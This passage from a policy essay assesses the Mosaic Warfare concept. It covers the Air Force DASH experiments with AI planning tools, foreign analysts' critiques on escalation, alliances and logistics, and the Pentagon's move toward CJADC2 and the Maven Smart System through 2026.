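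For DASH 3, in September 2025, the Air Force gave seven teams a harder problem and brought in Canadian and British operators. The tools had to build whole courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the makeup of each force package. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) that they did so in less than a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tools' solutions were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions", which is close to what players in CSBA's games had said of the software.

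The comparison somewhat favors the software because it sets the best tools against typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff introduced problems such as airfield closures by hand. And a viable plan can still lose to an enemy who reacts well. Even so, DASH 3 is the best evidence so far that software can help commanders make better decisions as well as faster ones.

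Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, defended large numbers of courses of action in much the same way as Clark. He said a bomber might attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support, and that exploring many of them keeps options open as the situation changes. The DASH 3 figures suggest that quality matters more than quantity, at least for the first decision. If a staff writes three plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 86 percent (1 − 0.52³), compared with 97 percent for a single plan from the best tools.

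## How analysts and the Pentagon received it

Analysts in Japan, Norway and Australia have assessed Mosaic Warfare at length. They relied mainly on studies by the Mitchell Institute in 2019 and CSBA in 2020, and none was reviewing Hudson's 2021 report. Acquisition Talk, however, responded favorably to Hudson's March 2021 panel and applied Clark's argument for optionality to the defense budget. Once the Pentagon has committed money to particular projects years ahead, its managers can't delay a decision until they see which technologies turn out well.

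### Whether the concept was new

Takahashi (2020), in *軍事的意思決定概念の新旧比較分析* ("A comparison of old and new concepts of military decision-making"), complained that Mosaic Warfare's advocates had not consistently explained what was new about it. His article, published in the journal of Japan's naval staff college, identified three versions. DARPA's was largely about building and upgrading weapons faster, the Mitchell Institute wanted a web of sensors and weapons with few vulnerable nodes, and CSBA concentrated on the decisions of both sides. Takahashi thought the focus on decisions set the concept apart from network-centric warfare, and that defense planners could not ignore it.

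Reichborn-Kjennerud (2022), of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, had similar doubts in *Mosaic Warfare og fremtidig amerikansk krigføring* ("Mosaic Warfare and future American warfare"), a report for Norway's Defence Commission. He couldn't see clearly how decision-centric warfare differed from earlier information-centric ideas, except that it involved more than networking one's own forces. He also thought CSBA came close to attacking a straw man by treating the armed services' own new concepts as plans for attrition.

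He found the challenge to how the Pentagon buys equipment most original. Planners would start from a mission, such as hunting submarines, and compare ways of doing it, instead of improving each service's existing ships and aircraft. He recommended that Norway explore this approach, though he was skeptical of much of the rest.

In *Aligning Emerging Concepts and Capabilities With Mosaic Warfare*, Fryer (2024), the most enthusiastic of the three, calls for the Australian military to adopt the concept. Australia's strategy is deterrence by denial, which means persuading an adversary that an attack would fail. Fryer supports the case for more options with cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, a system can control a situation only if its responses are at least as varied as the situation. For example, if an enemy can attack in ten ways that each need a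 different response, a defender with six responses will leave at least four unanswered.

Ashby's law sets only a minimum number of responses, however, and a defender with ten could still have the wrong ten. Fryer also overstates CSBA's study when he says it found that $100 billion would buy enough mosaic forces for deterrence by denial. CSBA spent roughly that sum from a hypothetical budget to build a force for its wargames. The games began with crises already under way, so they could not test deterrence.

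CNAS's *More than Half the Battle* (2021), by Chris Dougherty, offers a rival idea called "degradation dominance". Dougherty doubts that the United States can regain the information superiority it had in the Gulf War. He wants US forces to work well enough with damaged networks, and to do proportional damage to Chinese and Russian networks, so that neither country expects to win by attacking US command systems. His model is the period after Vietnam, when the US military turned its weakness at night fighting into a strength.

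Dougherty and Clark agree on much, including mission command, deception, the use of AI to speed up decisions, and software that translates between incompatible systems. But Clark wants US commanders to have more options than their opponents, while Dougherty would settle for keeping enough options after an attack. Much of Dougherty's program is training and reorganization, which US forces could start with the ships and aircraft they already have.

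### Supply and long wars

Reichborn-Kjennerud objects that Mosaic Warfare assumes a short, decisive war in which dispersed forces are easily supplied. This is a fair criticism of CSBA's wargames but less fair to the authors, who suggested some remedies for the supply problem. They have not shown that these would work under missile attack.

The subject comes up again in *Integrated by Mission—Federated for Execution*, a later Hudson paper that Clark and Patt wrote with Arun Seraphin of the National Defense Industrial Association, an industry group. The paper criticizes the services' JADC2 projects for concentrating on networks and neglecting logistics and protection, among other things. That is a reason to include supply in the planning software, but doing so would not reduce the fuel and spare parts the small units would need.

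The authors have conceded less about attrition. According to Hudson Institute, the July 2021 follow-up report held that attrition was "receding" as a way to achieve national security objectives. That December, Clark allowed an exception for governments fighting for survival. Two months later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war went on for years with enormous losses of soldiers and equipment.

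A mosaic force might still do well in a long war if its losses were cheaper, as they were in CSBA's third game. The advantage would last only as long as industry could replace the lost units. Seraphin and his co-authors argue that spreading a weapon system's parts among several suppliers would allow larger-scale production than any single contractor could manage. If so, the outcome would depend on industrial production as well as on decisions, as it does in attrition warfare.

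### Deterrence and allies

CSBA argued that an opponent who can't predict how US forces will fight will hesitate to attack. Reichborn-Kjennerud replied that the same uncertainty could provoke an attack, because an opponent with very little warning time may feel safer striking first. Who is right probably depends on what the opponent is unsure about. An opponent that doubts its own attack would work has a reason to wait, but waiting becomes dangerous if it doubts that it could survive a US attack.

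He also faults US military concepts since the 1980s for planning strikes deep inside nuclear-armed countries while hardly discussing nuclear escalation. An enemy whose most important military systems are under attack may have to choose between escalating quickly and losing them. The criticism fits the Mitchell Institute's version best, since it aims to make the enemy's whole system collapse. CSBA's version focuses more on stopping the enemy from reaching its objective, but it also includes attacks on command systems. CSBA also deliberately set its wargames in conflicts unlikely to escalate.

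Dougherty does address escalation and tries to use it to the United States' advantage. He would disperse US command systems and involve more allies in running them, so that China or Russia could disable them only by widening a war that it wanted to keep small. This could deter an attack, but if deterrence failed, the war might be larger.

Takahashi also points out that a carrier group reassures allies partly because it is large and visible. He says CSBA concedes that a more complex force could undermine the predictability and staying power that reassurance and deterrence depend on, and that allies might then act independently. CSBA therefore recommends keeping some traditional forces, and Takahashi expects the balance between the two kinds of force to become a major question of defense policy. He adds that allies will decide for themselves whether to reorganize, and that a US force built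 differently from theirs may have more trouble operating with them.

Reichborn-Kjennerud worries about the opposite problem, that allies might have to integrate too closely. For Norwegian units to join a mosaic force, Norway would have to match US equipment, tactics and data so closely that the two militaries would be almost one organization. Norway might then have little control over its own operations, particularly if American software assigned the tasks.

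### Judgment at high speed

Military theorists use the term operational art for connecting battles to a government's political aims, and software that plans faster does not do this for a commander. CSBA argues that commanders would have more time for it because machines would rearrange units. Takahashi finds this treatment too brief. Until the software has proved reliable, he writes, the military will need officers educated to judge where a series of fast decisions is leading, and the main publications on Mosaic Warfare do not discuss how to train them.

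He draws a historical comparison with Helmuth von Moltke, the 19th-century Prussian chief of staff whose system of delegation was a forerunner of mission command. The Prussian army gave its officers wide freedom but selected them carefully and educated them rigorously. Planning software could improve junior officers' tactics, but it would not teach them when their government would prefer to hold back.

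Takahashi also asks how commanders would find an "offramp" from escalation when events move in minutes or seconds. Reichborn-Kjennerud thinks CSBA's own results make this worry more serious. CSBA concluded from its games that commanders would probably take more risks with uncrewed units, and he expects them to seize tactical opportunities with less thought for the consequences. The mosaic team's many small, risky actions worked in the third game, but in a confrontation between nuclear powers, any one such action might widen the war.

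The concept gives the commander the final say over each plan, which leaves room for political judgment if there is time for it. The Air Force's DASH experiments do little to settle the matter, because a plan can be tactically valid and still escalate a conflict the government wants to contain.

### Ukraine as a comparison, and China as a competitor

A month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Clark and Patt (2022), in *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities*, cited Ukraine's improvised networks as support for their views. Ukrainian fighters had combined Turkish TB2 drones, Switchblade attack drones, Javelin anti-tank missiles, cell phones and Starlink satellite terminals without waiting for their defense ministry to write requirements. Reichborn-Kjennerud also thought distributed forces and command had probably helped Ukraine considerably against a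 more rigid Russian military. All three cautioned that it was early to draw conclusions.

The comparison supports the claim that people in the field can combine simple systems quickly and usefully. It provides much less evidence about human command and machine control, because in Clark and Patt's account the fighters did the combining themselves. The later course of the war also showed that a military with inventive networks of small units can still end up in a war of attrition.

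China may be developing something similar. Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, describes a Chinese concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare as either China's version of CJADC2 or a countermeasure to it. The name alone does not show that the PLA has adopted Mosaic Warfare's methods, but other countries can also build drones and planning software.

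Delegation might be harder to copy. Fryer writes that adversaries' operators generally have little autonomy, and Dougherty sees China and Russia centralizing and automating their command systems further. He hopes US forces can therefore cope better with chaos. But planning software could also give a centralized military many more options without requiring it to trust junior officers, at least while its communications work. By Ashby's law, each side would then need more variety to keep up with the other. Reichborn-Kjennerud criticizes CSBA for not accounting for such changes in how China and Russia fight.

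### From universal standards to particular missions

DARPA was the first to act on its Mosaic Warfare concept. Takahashi describes three of its programs: one to keep track of crowded airspace, one to equip a unit of about 300 people to operate inside enemy defenses, and one to build pilots' trust in AI for air combat. In an August 2020 trial for the air combat program, an AI from Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

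Getting the rest of the Pentagon to change was harder. Hudson's July 2021 report proposed "mission integration", in which commanders would tailor a force to a specific problem shortly before using it, down to details such as radio signals, warheads and jamming algorithms. The report identified the main obstacle as a system of requirements and budgets designed to deliver uniform equipment on a predictable schedule.

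Clark wanted new cells on regional commanders' staffs, and Mosaic Warfare's advocates also called for a budget that assigns money to missions, such as destroying air defenses, instead of to weapons. Reichborn-Kjennerud saw benefits in this but expected the services to resist because they compete fiercely for funds. Lieutenant General Crall shared the frustration with the existing system, telling Hudson's March 2021 panel that new technology had to wait for a five-year budget plan and that he might no longer want it by the time it arrived.

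The Pentagon published a summary of its JADC2 strategy on March 17, 2022. Clark and Patt responded with their report *One-Size-Fits-None* and the shorter article that cited Ukraine. The article compares JADC2 to the early Ford Model T, which came in one color with no options, and gives three reasons why a centrally managed version would fail:

- The US military has hundreds of networks, and synchronizing them all would be a vast undertaking.
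- Universal standards suited the landline telephone system but are too rigid for war.
- Most units first work with another service's units when they arrive in the region where they might fight.

Clark and Patt wanted the Pentagon to connect a smaller set of forces, chosen to solve regional commanders' current problems. They said Congress had already created a suitable pilot program in the fiscal 2022 defense authorization act. Indo-Pacific Command would identify its most important operational problems, and the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office would assemble government and commercial systems to solve them. Clark and Patt proposed extending this method to other commands and giving Indo-Pacific Command a joint headquarters to use the results. The pilot closely resembles mission integration, but they do not claim to have inspired it.

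JADC2 meanwhile kept growing, and by August 2023 it had become CJADC2 (Demarest, 2023, *Why ‘JADC2′ needs yet another ‘C,’ according to Pentagon officials*). In February 2024, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version, meaning a first one good enough to use. *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) traces it to a series of experiments led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

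In *Joint Integration Emerging as the Solution for CJADC2*, Clark and Patt concluded that the Pentagon was coming around to their approach. They said it had begun to connect specific systems for specific problems after years of pursuing universal standards. A Senate bill then pending would have required one Pentagon office to build prototypes for commanders' most pressing problems, another to buy the missing parts, and the CDAO to integrate the results. A separate spending bill would have moved several budget lines for software and networking to the CDAO, so that one office would fund integration itself. These proposals were close to what the two had recommended, although they had an interest in seeing them that way. In their paper with Seraphin, however, they called CJADC2 "increasingly nebulous" and found that each service was still pursuing its own version.

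### Maven and the state of CJADC2 in 2026

CJADC2 now depends heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software grew out of Project Maven, the image-analysis effort that Clark, Patt and Schramm criticized in 2019. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a platform that draws on many data feeds and supports intelligence, targeting and a growing number of CJADC2 functions. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

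Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March on a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. The Pentagon then requested more than $2 billion for its joint command and control program in fiscal 2027, up from just over $240 million in planned spending for 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Officials said the money would turn "fragmented deployments" into a joint system.

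By September, all the combatant commands were using Maven, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, readiness and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data.

This is a major commitment to AI-assisted decision-making, but it is not clear evidence that the Pentagon has adopted decision-centric warfare. A common platform for every command is closer to the shared picture of network-centric warfare than to context-centric C3. Maven's main uses, intelligence and targeting, also differ from assembling a new force package for each task. The Air Force's DASH tools are closer to that, but they are still experiments.

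Other changes that fit the concept have separate origins. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps had their own plans for dispersed operations before CSBA's study. Walton's 2021 slides likewise present Mosaic Warfare as the second and third waves of an evolution that JADC2 had begun. AFLCMC's *C3BM celebrates third year with innovation, integration* reports that the Air Force has sent a portable operations center to a task force in the Horn of Africa, but the service developed the center under its own Advanced Battle Management System.

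Clark and Patt still have access to senior officials. In June 2026 they hosted Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for a Hudson Institute discussion of AI on the battlefield. The strongest case for their influence is the shift toward solving commanders' specific problems. Congress and the Pentagon moved in the direction Clark and Patt had recommended, though the war in Ukraine and slow progress on universal standards were pushing the same way.

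It is hard to establish from outside how well the commands can now work together. When DefenseScoop asked in August 2026 about the state of CJADC2 integration across the commands, a Pentagon official did not answer directly (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026), published that May, judged that US military doctrine, organization and acquisition were still not suited to the speed and integration required. Hudson's July 2021 report had made much the same complaint about the Pentagon's institutions.
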